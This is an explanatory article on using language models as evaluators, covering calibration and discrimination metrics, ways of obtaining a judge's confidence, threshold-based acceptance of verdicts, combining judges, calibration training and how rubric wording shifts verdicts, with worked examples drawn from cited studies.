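# Calibration and framing sensitivity of language models used as evaluators

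## How a language model judges and what calibration means

In research on language models, a judge is a language model that grades, compares or flags the output of another model or of a person. Developers use judges for work that no program can check, such as a summary or a piece of medical advice, because human readers are slow and expensive. The judge returns a verdict, such as "pass", and often a confidence, which is the estimated probability that the verdict is right. A company could use the confidence to accept some verdicts automatically and send doubtful ones to a person. This works only if verdicts given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

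The use of language models as judges spread after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Part of the evidence came from MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a written rubric as the default grader for open-ended work. Developers also use judges' verdicts as rewards in training. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) describes judges used in production at the job site Indeed to check claims in generated text, such as a candidate's years of experience, against the source document.

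### The parts of a judge prompt

An invented prompt shows what a judge typically receives:

> You are helping a newspaper check summaries before they go online. A summary passes only if the article supports every statement in it. Article: "The council voted 7 to 4 on Tuesday to close the Elm Street bridge until March." Summary: "The council voted unanimously to close the Elm Street bridge." Reply PASS or FAIL, then give the probability, from 0 to 100, that your reply is correct.

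The summary is the item, and the article is the evidence the judge checks it against. In other tasks the evidence may be search results, a reference answer or nothing at all, and including it can greatly affect the judge's accuracy. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as right in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt, and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference answer.

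The rubric is the written criteria and the scale. Here, the criteria are the sentence about what a summary needs to pass, and the scale is the choice between PASS and FAIL. Everything left over is framing, which has no bearing on whether the council was unanimous. It includes the remark about the newspaper, the exact wording and layout, the request for a probability, and any earlier conversation.

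Verdicts come in three main kinds. The judge may give a single score, say from 1 to 10. It may return pass or fail, either once or for each item on a checklist; in the checklists of Asgari and colleagues, an output passes only if every answer is yes. Or it may make a pairwise choice, naming the better of two answers or declaring a tie. Xie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Uncertainty in Large Language Model Evaluations*, write the single score as

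$$s = f(q, r; c, \theta),$$

where *q* is the instruction given to the candidate model, *r* its response, *c* the set of criteria and *θ* the parameters of the judge. The pairwise version has two responses in place of one. Neither formula has a term for framing, which is harmless only if framing makes no difference.

How well a judge distinguishes between answers depends partly on the kind of verdict it gives. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) had GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs of answers in two ways. When it scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, the scores tied in 59.8% of pairs, and picking the higher score captured 21.1% of the gain that perfect selection would bring over a random pick. When it compared the two answers directly, ties fell to 3.9% and the captured gain rose to 61.2%. (Both gains are inflated by 500 very easy control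 pairs.) The separate scores had left out much of what the judge could distinguish. However, pairwise comparison can require many more judgments, since the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models being compared.

Protocols also differ in smaller ways. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) sorts them by whether the judge writes a critique before its verdict, after it or not at all, and by whether it assesses one criterion per call or all of them together. The order of critique and verdict affects what some kinds of confidence can measure.

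### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Testing a confidence requires a reference label, the answer that the tester treats as right. Labels may come from people, from executable tests or from some more thorough process. Let *p* be the confidence attached to a verdict, and let *y* be 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it does not. The judge is calibrated if, for every value *c* that its confidence takes,

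$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid p = c) = c.$$

This is a property of a collection of verdicts. A single wrong verdict at 90% proves nothing, because one in ten of them should be wrong. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right verdicts in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the bins:

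$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The measured calibration error depends on how the tester draws the bins. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) also points out that a model can drive the error towards zero by giving its own average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, though nobody could tell from those numbers which answers to doubt.

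Telling right from wrong is discrimination. The common measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict carries a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(p^{+} > p^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p^{+} = p^{-}).$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so adding ten points to each of them would not change it.

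The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Suppose a judge assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 verdicts and 70 are right. The calibration gap is 20 points. Each right verdict contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the Brier score is (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.25. A judge that always assigned 50% would also score 0.25, whatever its accuracy. If the judge had assigned 70% to every verdict, the gap would be zero and the score would fall to (70 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.49) / 100 = 0.21. Its confidence would still not distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones, because it would be the same for all of them.

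A more useful judge would vary its confidence from verdict to verdict. For example, it might assign 90% confidence to 50 verdicts, of which 45 are right, and 50% to the other 50, of which 25 are right. Its accuracy would still be 70%.

| Confidence on 100 verdicts, 70 of them right | Calibration gap | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all | 20 points | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% on all | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
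| 90% on half, 50% on half | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 |

The last row is the only one in which a company could accept half the verdicts at a known error rate of 10% and have people check the rest. Moving from the first row to the second requires only a set of labelled verdicts and a subtraction. Reaching the third row requires information about individual verdicts, which a uniform adjustment cannot supply.

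The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. But the score falls with higher accuracy as well as with better calibration. For a judge that always gives the same confidence *c* and is right a share *a* of the time, the score is *a*(1 − *a*) + (*c* − *a*)², and only the second term measures calibration. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 four-option questions. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence each time. The most accurate model and the best-calibrated one both scored 0.103. Reports of the Brier score therefore need to include accuracy and the signed gap.

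### Where the number comes from

With the bridge prompt, the model states its confidence as a number, which any model that writes text can do. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) tests judges this way by requesting a true-or-false verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100 in a single call. The drawback is that the stated number depends both on whether the model has any internal signal of doubt and on whether it puts that signal into words accurately.

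A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A tester can read the token probabilities of PASS and FAIL at the point where the verdict goes and divide the larger by their sum. This requires no extra call, but many providers withhold the probabilities. Anthropic has never released them for its Claude models, Hsiao notes, and Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

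A tester can also run the same prompt several times with some randomness in token choice, and use the share of runs that give the most common verdict as the confidence. If eight of ten runs return a pass, the confidence is 80%. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, got their best results from this method with ten runs, which takes roughly ten times the computation. Agreement measures how steady the verdict is, so a judge that misreads the rubric in the same way every time would reach 100%.

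The remaining method, a linear probe, uses the model's activations, the long lists of numbers a network computes as it processes text. Radharapu and colleagues recorded a judge's activations at the last token and trained a simple linear model to predict from them whether the verdict was right, minimising the Brier score. The method requires access to the model's internals and a set of labelled verdicts. Their probe was not fully independent of stated confidence, because they first had the judge express its uncertainty in words so that the probe could use that too.

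These methods can give very different results for the same judge. With Llama 70B judging which of two answers was correct, Radharapu and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.131 for stated confidence, 0.208 for agreement among samples and 0.025 for the probe. The probe had an advantage because it was trained on labelled examples from the same dataset. Landesberg compared stated and token probabilities on 490 pairs and found average gaps of 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. Among pairs where the token probability of "A" averaged 0.98, A was the better answer 61% of the time.

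Part of the explanation is when the model produces the verdict token. If the judge has just written three sentences explaining why a summary is unfaithful, FAIL is almost certain to come next, however weak those sentences are. Qi and colleagues saw an extreme case when their judge had to return its verdict in a fixed data format. At least 99.4% of the token probabilities on public benchmarks exceeded 0.999, and values that are nearly constant can't separate correct verdicts from incorrect ones. Token probability in this setting measures how well the verdict fits the text before it, and the evidence affects that probability only through that text.

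The ranking can reverse without the preceding analysis. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions and read the probabilities of the option letters directly. These token probabilities were the best calibrated, and stated numbers were the worst. The models were answering questions rather than judging, so the result does not contradict Landesberg's, but it does show that no single ranking of the methods holds in every setting.

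Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, isolated the effect of the preceding text. Using five open models and four sets of questions, they kept each answer and its correctness label the same and measured the answer's token probability after different prompts. After the question alone, the average probability was 0.149 and the AUROC was 0.568. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, these rose to 0.732 and 0.757. Since AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, the prompt had changed how the answers ranked, which no rescaling could undo.

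Whether token probabilities or stated confidence is the better signal can depend on the criterion, even with the same judge and the same general way of prompting it. In Qi and colleagues' production tests with GPT-4.1-mini, token probabilities discriminated better on whether a skill was relevant to a job (AUROC 0.840 against 0.610), but stated confidence discriminated better on whether a text promised too much (0.735 against 0.602).

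### What a confidence is about

A probability has to be about a specific proposition. If a judge prompt asks only for "your confidence", an answer of "90%" could refer to any of several propositions.

Calibration tests a judge's confidence that its verdict matches the reference label, which is different from confidence that the answer is good. A judge may give an essay 4 out of 10 and have very good reason to be 95% confident that an expert would give the same score. The two kinds of confidence are easy to confuse when the verdict is pass or fail, because 90% confidence in FAIL means a 10% chance that the item deserves a pass. Researchers use confidence numbers both as probabilities that a verdict is correct and as measures of quality. Hsiao checks them as probabilities on tasks about factual accuracy, and elsewhere checks whether they rank summaries in the same order as experts' five-point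 ratings. A judge could rank summaries well and still give badly calibrated probabilities.

Firmness is another separate property, because a model can defend an error firmly or give up a correct verdict at the first objection. *Certainty robustness* (2026) studies something close to firmness, which is whether models keep their answers when a follow-up prompt challenges them. *Position* (2026) distinguishes the estimate a model makes, before producing anything, that it will answer a question correctly from its estimate that a finished solution is correct. For a judge, the first would describe its expected accuracy on items of this sort, and the second its chance of being right about this one.

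Measuring calibration also requires a rule for when a verdict counts as correct. A score of 7 out of 10 could be correct only if an expert also gave a 7, or if the expert gave anything from 6 to 8. Qi and colleagues turned experts' five-point ratings of summaries into yes-or-no labels by counting 4.3 and above as consistent with the source. A different cutoff would have changed which verdicts were correct, and therefore the measured calibration, even though the judge was the same.

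A judge's confidence can be well calibrated for one proposition but fail to identify errors about another. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a panel of three judges checked claims against evidence and could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. The panel picked a side on 28 of 150 claims with conflicting evidence. Its confidence concerned which side the evidence favoured, not whether it should pick one. That confidence was well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.07, but no threshold the researchers tried could separate these mistakes from correct verdicts.

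Some researchers and developers argue that a judge's confidence, though often too high, carries enough information about its errors that labelled examples can correct that confidence and make it useful. Others argue that confidence depends on the prompt as much as on the model, since a different rubric or wording may change the question the judge is answering. Some also argue that asking the same model about the same item in a new conversation shows how much the original context influenced its verdict. Sceptics argue against relying on any of the judge's own outputs and say that only outside labels can show calibration, because a model's judgments may all share the same error.

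## The case that a judge's confidence can be corrected and used

People who hold this view think labelled examples can correct a judge's overconfidence. If a judge is right more often when it reports 95% confidence than when it reports 80%, a developer can measure how often it is right at each level and choose a threshold above which to accept its verdicts without a human check. The reported confidence can be inaccurate at first, as long as it ranks verdicts better than chance and the arrangement works better than the alternatives, which Radharapu and colleagues describe as trusting every verdict blindly or reviewing all of them by hand.

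### How far judges overstate their confidence

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers to questions about knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. One answer in each pair is correct and the other contains a subtle error, so the reference label does not depend on taste. The paper measured stated confidence, agreement among ten runs and, for eight of the models, token probability.

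The expected calibration error of the judges' stated confidence ranged from 11.8 percentage points for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B to 74.2 for Mistral-Nemo, a small open model. It was 26.4 points for GPT-4.1 and 39.3 for GPT-4o. Measuring confidence by agreement across ten runs instead gave a larger error for nine of the 14 judges, including GPT-4.1 (34.9 points), and a smaller one for five, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (7.2 points, down from 12.1).

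The largest of these figures may partly reflect how the judges were scored. Six judges were right on fewer than half the pairs, and Mistral-Nemo on only 20%, when guessing would get 50%. Results so far below chance suggest that the scoring counted more than wrong choices as errors, perhaps including verdicts that changed when the two answers swapped places. A judge choosing between two answers has no reason to report confidence below 50%, so Mistral-Nemo would have had a gap of 30 points even if it had reported 50% every time. This does not explain the overconfidence of the stronger judges.

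Confidence also carries information, even though it is too high. Xie and colleagues tested this with 220 pairs of answers about the 2024 Olympics, a topic they chose because it would be unfamiliar to the judges. Across six judges, accuracy rose with the token probability of the verdict, but confidence was still far too high. GPT-4o's average confidence on these pairs was 0.97, while its F1 score, which measures how well its choices matched those of human experts, was 0.68.

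### Accepting verdicts above a threshold

Tian and colleagues argue that the expected calibration error is a poor guide for a developer who wants to filter verdicts, because it averages over the whole range of confidence and the decisions depend on the ends. They propose the TH-Score. It takes only the verdicts whose confidence lies within a margin *ε* of 100% or of 0%, and combines their accuracy *a* with the percentage *P* of all verdicts that they make up:

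$$\text{TH-Score} = \left(e^{\,a - 0.5} - 1\right) \times P.$$

The score is zero if half of these verdicts are right and negative if fewer are. It rises with the judge's accuracy at the ends of the scale and with the share of its verdicts that fall there. In the main experiments *ε* is 10 points. GPT-4.1 placed 38% of its verdicts within that distance of either end and was right on 83.5% of them, which gives (e^0.335 − 1) × 38 = 15.1. The published score is 7.55, and the other published scores are also about half of what the formula gives, so the ranking of judges doesn't change. The score also rises with accuracy at the bottom of the scale, where a calibrated judge would nearly always be wrong. With only two options, few verdicts should fall there, so in practice the score measures the top end.

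The figures behind the score are more useful to a developer than the score itself. Tian and colleagues report accuracy and coverage (the share of verdicts accepted) at three margins. A developer can use these to work out what would happen if they accepted GPT-4.1's verdicts above different thresholds. The counts below assume that GPT-4.1 never reported a confidence under 15%.

| Accept verdicts above | Accepted, of 350 | Wrong among those accepted | Sent to people |
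|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 0 | 346 |
| 90% | 133 | 22 (17%) | 217 |
| 85% | 260 | 80 (31%) | 90 |
| No threshold | 350 | 129 (37%) | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from 90% to 85% saves people 127 checks and lets through another 58 errors. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does compared with the effort of a check. A developer who took the judge's confidence literally would expect at most 10% errors above the 90% threshold but would get 17%.

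Subtracting one row from the next gives the accuracy within each confidence band. GPT-4.1 was right on 83% of verdicts with confidence above 90%, 54% of those between 85% and 90%, and 46% of the rest. A simple correction replaces each reported confidence with the accuracy of its band, so a reported 88% becomes 54%. This lets the developer estimate the error rate, but it doesn't change the trade-off between coverage and error.

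The estimates are also less precise when they are based on fewer labels. With 133 verdicts, the 17% could plausibly be anything from 10% to 23%. The perfect record above 95% is very weak evidence because it covers only four verdicts, and a judge that was wrong half the time would get all four right about once in 16 tries.

One objection is that the threshold fits only one judge. If the developer kept the 90% threshold but replaced GPT-4.1 with Mistral-Nemo, the system would accept 89% of the verdicts, and four in five of those would be wrong. Defenders of the view can reasonably answer that each judge needs its own threshold, and that a few hundred labelled verdicts are enough to set one. But the developer would then need new labels whenever the judge or the task changes.

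The same confidence figure also means different things for different kinds of verdict. Xie and colleagues had six judges assess answers to the MT-Bench questions and recorded the token probability of each verdict. It averaged 65.4% when the judges scored single answers and 79.7% when they compared two. For GPT-4o the averages were 42% and 70%. The researchers suggest that judges are less sure how to score an answer when they have nothing to compare it with. But the scales may explain much of the difference. A single score had ten possible values, from 0 to 9, while a comparison had only three (the first answer, the second or a tie). A judge that spread its probability evenly would give each verdict 10% when scoring and 33% when comparing. A judge undecided between a 6 and a 7 also has low confidence in either score, even though the two are nearly the same. The higher average therefore does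 not prove that comparisons are more often right, and a threshold of 75% would accept very different shares of verdicts in the two formats.

### Graders that pass doubtful answers to people

Marking students' work is a natural place to try this arrangement, because teachers have plenty of marked answers to use as labels and can mark doubtful cases themselves. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had seven open models, from 4 billion to 120 billion parameters, decide whether students' answers met rubric items. The answers came from datasets in chemistry (RiceChem), general science (SciEntsBank) and electronics (Beetle). The researchers compared the models' stated confidence, agreement among five runs and token probability, without correcting any of these measures.

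Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error, averaging 0.166, against 0.229 for agreement and 0.235 for token probability. Agreement was poorly calibrated because it hardly varied. All five runs gave the same verdict 89.5% of the time, which put confidence at 100%, but the graders were right on roughly three-quarters of those verdicts. Among the four larger models, token probability separated right verdicts from wrong ones about as well as stated confidence did, with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.66 on the three datasets. Its calibration error was larger mainly because its confidence values were higher, which can be corrected using labels.

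The weak discrimination matters more. The researchers calculated the largest share of verdicts that a school could accept while keeping errors among them under a limit. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the best-calibrated grader, with an average calibration error of 0.100. On the general science answers, a school could accept about 20% of this model's verdicts under a 10% error limit, and only 11.5% under a 5% limit. The highest share for any grader under the 5% limit was 19.5%. On the chemistry answers, which were longer, the four larger models averaged less than 4% even under the 10% limit. A teacher who kept to the 5% limit would still have to mark at least four-fifths of the answers.

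Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues recommend using stated confidence to decide which grades to accept, since it costs nothing extra. They add that users should base the threshold on the scores a particular model gives. A threshold of 50% would filter out almost nothing, because 86% of all the stated confidences and token probabilities were above 80%.

Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, built a grader that runs Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-72B ten times on each answer and abstains unless enough of the runs agree. They raised the required agreement in steps from 55% to 95% (in practice, all ten runs). With two possible grades, correct and incorrect, accuracy on the graded answers rose from 77.4% to 81.1%, while the share of answers graded fell from 98.2% to 85.6%. With five possible grades, accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.1% and the share fell from 92.8% to 54%.

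These figures imply that the extra verdicts withheld on the two-grade scale were right about 52% of the time. That is close to guessing between two options, so the grader was abstaining where it should. On the five-grade scale, the withheld verdicts were also right about 52% of the time, but that is not so far below the 64% for the verdicts it kept, and the school would have had to mark almost half the answers itself. Even when all ten runs agreed, 19% of the two-grade verdicts and 36% of the five-grade verdicts were wrong. Full agreement is the strictest threshold possible with ten runs, so raising the threshold can't remove these errors.

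### Combining several judges

If a judge's confidence does not distinguish its errors from its correct judgments, other judges may supply the missing information. Tian and colleagues propose LLM-as-a-Fuser, in which several judges first assess the same pair of answers and each returns a choice, a confidence and a written explanation. A further model, the Fuser, receives these along with the question and the two answers. It is prompted to note the confidences but give more weight to the quality of the explanations, to check the answers itself, and to return its own choice and confidence. A majority vote would use only the choices, so it could not favour one judge with a good reason over three with bad ones.

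Qwen3-235B reached 86.3% accuracy on JudgeBench as the Fuser, compared with 77.4% when judging alone, and its calibration error fell from 11.8 to 6.4 points. Part of the gain came from having more judges, since a majority vote reached 80.0% with a calibration error of 10.8 points. The explanations seem to account for the rest. The Fuser disagreed with the majority on 46 pairs and was right on 34 of them.

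Other Fusers did much worse. GPT-4o disagreed with the majority on 118 pairs and was right on six, which left its accuracy at 49.7%, the same as when it judged alone. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 76.9% to 68.6%, and its calibration error rose by 9 points. Weak judges improved the most. Mistral-Nemo gained 47 points of accuracy but was still well below the majority vote, which it could have copied. Only four of the 12 models tried as Fusers beat the majority vote on accuracy. The developer therefore needs labels to find a good one, and choosing the best of 12 on the same 350 pairs makes its result look somewhat better than it would on new pairs. Every verdict also requires a call to each judge in the group and another to the Fuser.

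### Reading confidence from the judge's activations

A linear probe needs only one run of one judge. Radharapu and colleagues trained each probe on 4,000 pairs of answers from the Preference Proxy Evaluations dataset. Half the pairs had an objectively correct answer, and the other half were labeled with human preferences. The judge reasoned about each pair in writing and then gave its verdict. The researchers recorded its last-token activations from one layer near the middle of the network, because middle layers had worked best in trials. They then paired each list of activations *h* with the outcome *y* (1 if the verdict was right, 0 if not).

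Training consists of finding a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

$$p = w \cdot h + b$$

comes as close as possible to *y*, measured by the Brier score. The program raises any result below 0 to 0 and lowers any above 1 to 1. After that the judge itself does not change. For each new verdict the program multiplies the activations by the weights and adds them up, which takes almost no computation, so the total cost is about a tenth of that of ten-run agreement.

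The main measure in these experiments was the Kuiper statistic, which avoids the arbitrary bins of the expected calibration error. To compute it, the researchers sort the verdicts by confidence and keep a running total of outcome minus confidence, giving more weight to the confident verdicts. The statistic is the difference between the total's highest and lowest values. On this measure too, the probe for Llama 70B did much better than stated confidence on held-out pairs with objectively correct answers, scoring 0.017 against 0.135.

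Datasets the probes were not trained on are a harder test. The next table gives expected calibration errors for two of the judges on two such datasets, JudgeBench and RewardBench.

| Judge and dataset | Stated confidence | Agreement of ten runs | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 32B, JudgeBench | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| Llama 70B, RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
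| Qwen 32B, RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probes did best on JudgeBench and worst on RewardBench, which is much easier. The eight judges in the study averaged 86% accuracy on RewardBench and 67% on JudgeBench. The probes had been trained on harder material and gave confidences that were too low on RewardBench, while the judges' stated confidence, which is usually too high, was about right. Radharapu and colleagues consider the probes' low confidence an advantage in fields like medicine and law, where accepting a wrong verdict does more harm than checking a right one. They also found that the probes gave high confidence to fewer verdicts than the judges did, but that those verdicts were more accurate. For a developer with easy material, the low confidence leads to unnecessary checks.

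The probes did much less to improve how well confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones. On JudgeBench, the AUROC for Llama 70B was 0.581 with the probe and 0.580 with stated confidence, and for Qwen 32B it was 0.712 and 0.692. Most of the improvement was therefore in how high the confidence scores were overall. A developer could try to correct that by adjusting stated confidence with the same 4,000 labels, but the calibration tests did not include that comparison, so it is unclear how much the activations themselves contribute.

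Probes also require access to a model's activations, so they can be used only on open models or by the companies that own closed ones. The researchers warn that a new probe may be needed if the judge is trained further. Stated confidence and the Fuser do not require this access, so the case for correcting confidence does not depend on probes.

### Whether models can learn to state confidence better

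Judges that reported more accurate confidence would need less correction. There is some evidence of progress, although it comes from models answering questions, not judging answers. In the latest ConfidenceBench results from ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the lowest Brier score, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. On an early version of the benchmark, with 100 questions and different scoring, the human tester scored 397 points and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored −574.

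Some of that progress is in accuracy, which the Brier score also rewards, but calibration has improved too. The calibration error of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell from 0.169 (Sonnet 4) to 0.110 (Sonnet 4.5) and then 0.096 (Sonnet 4.6). But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst Brier score of the 15 models, at 0.367, well behind both of Google's older 2.5 models. Questions about the future are harder still. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don’t Know?* (2025) used 300 questions from a prediction market and found all five models overconfident, with calibration errors from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting.

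Developers can also train a model directly to report more accurate confidence. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The reward can be *z* − (*c* − *z*)², where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence. This reward is higher for right answers and falls as the stated confidence gets further from *z*.

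*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training lowered the calibration error of Qwen3-8B but did not raise its AUROC. Before training, the model gave a confidence under 50% in fewer than 5% of its responses, whether they were right or wrong. The training adjusts each confidence value in proportion to how often the model already uses it, so a model that almost never gives 30% has almost no chance to learn when 30% would be appropriate. Qwen3-8B learned to move between a few high values until its average confidence matched its accuracy.

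Their remedy is to train the model on prepared examples before the reinforcement learning. The researchers let the model attempt each question 50 times, and set the confidence for each attempt halfway between the share of attempts that were right and that attempt's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model solves a question 80% of the time, a right attempt gets 0.9 and a wrong one 0.4. They then choose examples so that every confidence value appears equally often. This improved calibration and discrimination with all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, on 16 sets of maths and reasoning questions. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) found in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition* that trained confidence tracked accuracy only on questions close to the training data, so a judge trained this way would still need testing on its own task.

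## The case that confidence depends on the rubric and its wording

People who take this view accept that labelled examples can correct a judge's confidence, but think each correction holds only for one model with one prompt. A developer who rewrites the instructions would then learn little from the 83% accuracy that GPT-4.1 reached above 90% confidence. Yagubyan (2026) argues in *The Coin Flip Judge?* that if equivalent prompts lead to different verdicts, "the judge" has to mean the model and its prompt together. If so, GPT-4.1 would have no calibration of its own, and every new prompt would need new labels.

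### Rewording a question and changing it

Whether a changed verdict is a fault depends on what the developer changed. The bridge summary from the newspaper prompt wrongly called a 7 to 4 vote unanimous. If a developer reworded the criterion as "Pass the summary only if everything it states has support in the article," the question would be the same, so the verdict should still be FAIL. If the judge's confidence was 95% before the rewording, it should stay at about 95%.

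Suppose the developer instead writes, "A summary passes if it reports the council's decision correctly." The council did decide to close the bridge, so PASS is now a reasonable verdict. The judge's confidence may also fall, because it is unclear whether the vote count is part of the decision. If the judge still returned FAIL with 95% confidence, its verdict might not depend on the rubric.

When developers revise a rubric, they often change the question the judge is answering. *LegalScope* (2026), a test of legal reasoning, went through three versions. Under the original checklist, too many answers scored near the top of the scale. A stricter version deducted too much for ordinary omissions, and the final one kept a high standard for a score of 4 but dropped some of the automatic caps. The same answer could score differently under each version even if the judge were stable.

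Researchers can also change the question by accident. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) say they withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one of its instructions reversed the meaning of the answers. A consistent judge that answers YES to "Is this statement correct?" will answer NO to "Does this statement contain an error?", and a program that compares only the words of the answers would count this as instability.

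### How often rewording changes the verdict

The rebuilt JudgeSense has 880 items with human labels, and Bellibatlu and colleagues used it to test 25 judges. Each item comes with two instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The sensitivity score for judge *j* on task *t* is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts match:

$$\mathrm{JSS}(j,t) = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{(p,p') \in P_t} \delta\bigl(j(p), j(p')\bigr),$$

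where *P<sub>t</sub>* is the set of prompt pairs and *δ* is 1 if the verdicts are the same and 0 otherwise. One minus this score is the flip rate. Judges sometimes contradict themselves on identical prompts too, so the researchers also ran each prompt twice and subtracted that agreement:

$$\Delta\mathrm{JSS} = \mathrm{JSS}_{\text{para}} - \mathrm{JSS}_{\text{rep}}.$$

For example, in Claude Haiku's ratings of summary coherence, 20.8% of verdicts changed after rewording and 0.2% changed when the prompt stayed the same. Rewording therefore accounted for 20.6 percentage points. The table gives averages across judges.

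| Task | What the judge decides | Flip rate from rewording, beyond repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | How well a summary holds together, from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Factuality | Whether a statement is correct | 5.7 points |
| Preference | Which of two responses is better | 4.5 points |
| Relevance | Which of two passages better answers a query | 3.4 points |

The averages exclude any judge that agreed with itself on fewer than 90% of identical prompts in a task. One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash changed 37% of its coherence ratings both when the wording changed and when it stayed the same. Subtracting one rate from the other gives almost zero, but that much random variation could hide a large effect of wording.

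Bellibatlu and colleagues treat two points as the smallest effect that matters in practice. Once they allowed for the similarity of models from the same company, only the effects on coherence and factuality clearly exceeded that threshold. Larger models were not reliably steadier. On factuality, Alibaba's Qwen3 models lost 6.0 points from rewording at 8 billion parameters, 4.2 at 14 billion and 4.4 at 32 billion. On relevance, the 32-billion-parameter model lost the most, at 3.6 points.

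The study includes no OpenAI models. No independent reviewer checked that the instructions in each of the 40 pairs mean the same thing, so some of the measured effect may come from slight changes in the question.

Yagubyan ran a much smaller test, in which two OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared pairs of answers to ten questions, repeating each comparison 20 times with each of two prompts. The two prompts led to different majority verdicts in five of the 20 combinations of judge and question. Chance probably explains about one of these, since Yagubyan estimates that the majority of 20 runs matches the majority of 50 about 97% of the time. The answers were also close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 across the full study, so a small influence could have changed the verdict. The second prompt also included step-by-step instructions, so the prompts differed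 in more than wording.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, made smaller changes. They put typos in five words, added three line breaks or replaced five words with synonyms, and tested seven judges on text and images. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates students' ability together with the properties of exam questions. Here the outputs take the place of the students and the versions of the prompt take the place of the questions. The probability that output *j* scores at least *k* under prompt *p* is

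$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k \mid \theta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\bigl(-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})\bigr)},$$

where *θ<sub>j</sub>* is the quality of the output, *α<sub>p</sub>* is how sharply scores under that prompt separate better outputs from worse ones, and *β<sub>pk</sub>* sets the quality needed to reach score *k*. An output has the same quality under every prompt, but each prompt has its own *α* and *β*.

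To measure consistency, the researchers take outputs that received the same score and calculate how much their estimated quality varies under each of the four versions of the prompt. They then divide the standard deviation of the four results by their mean, and accept values up to 0.10. On one set of responses, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a value of 0.03 for helpfulness and 1.08 for complexity. No judge met the researchers' standards on every criterion, and image ratings were the least consistent, with values from 0.16 to 1.32. The four versions do not include a second run of the original prompt, so part of this variation may be ordinary noise.

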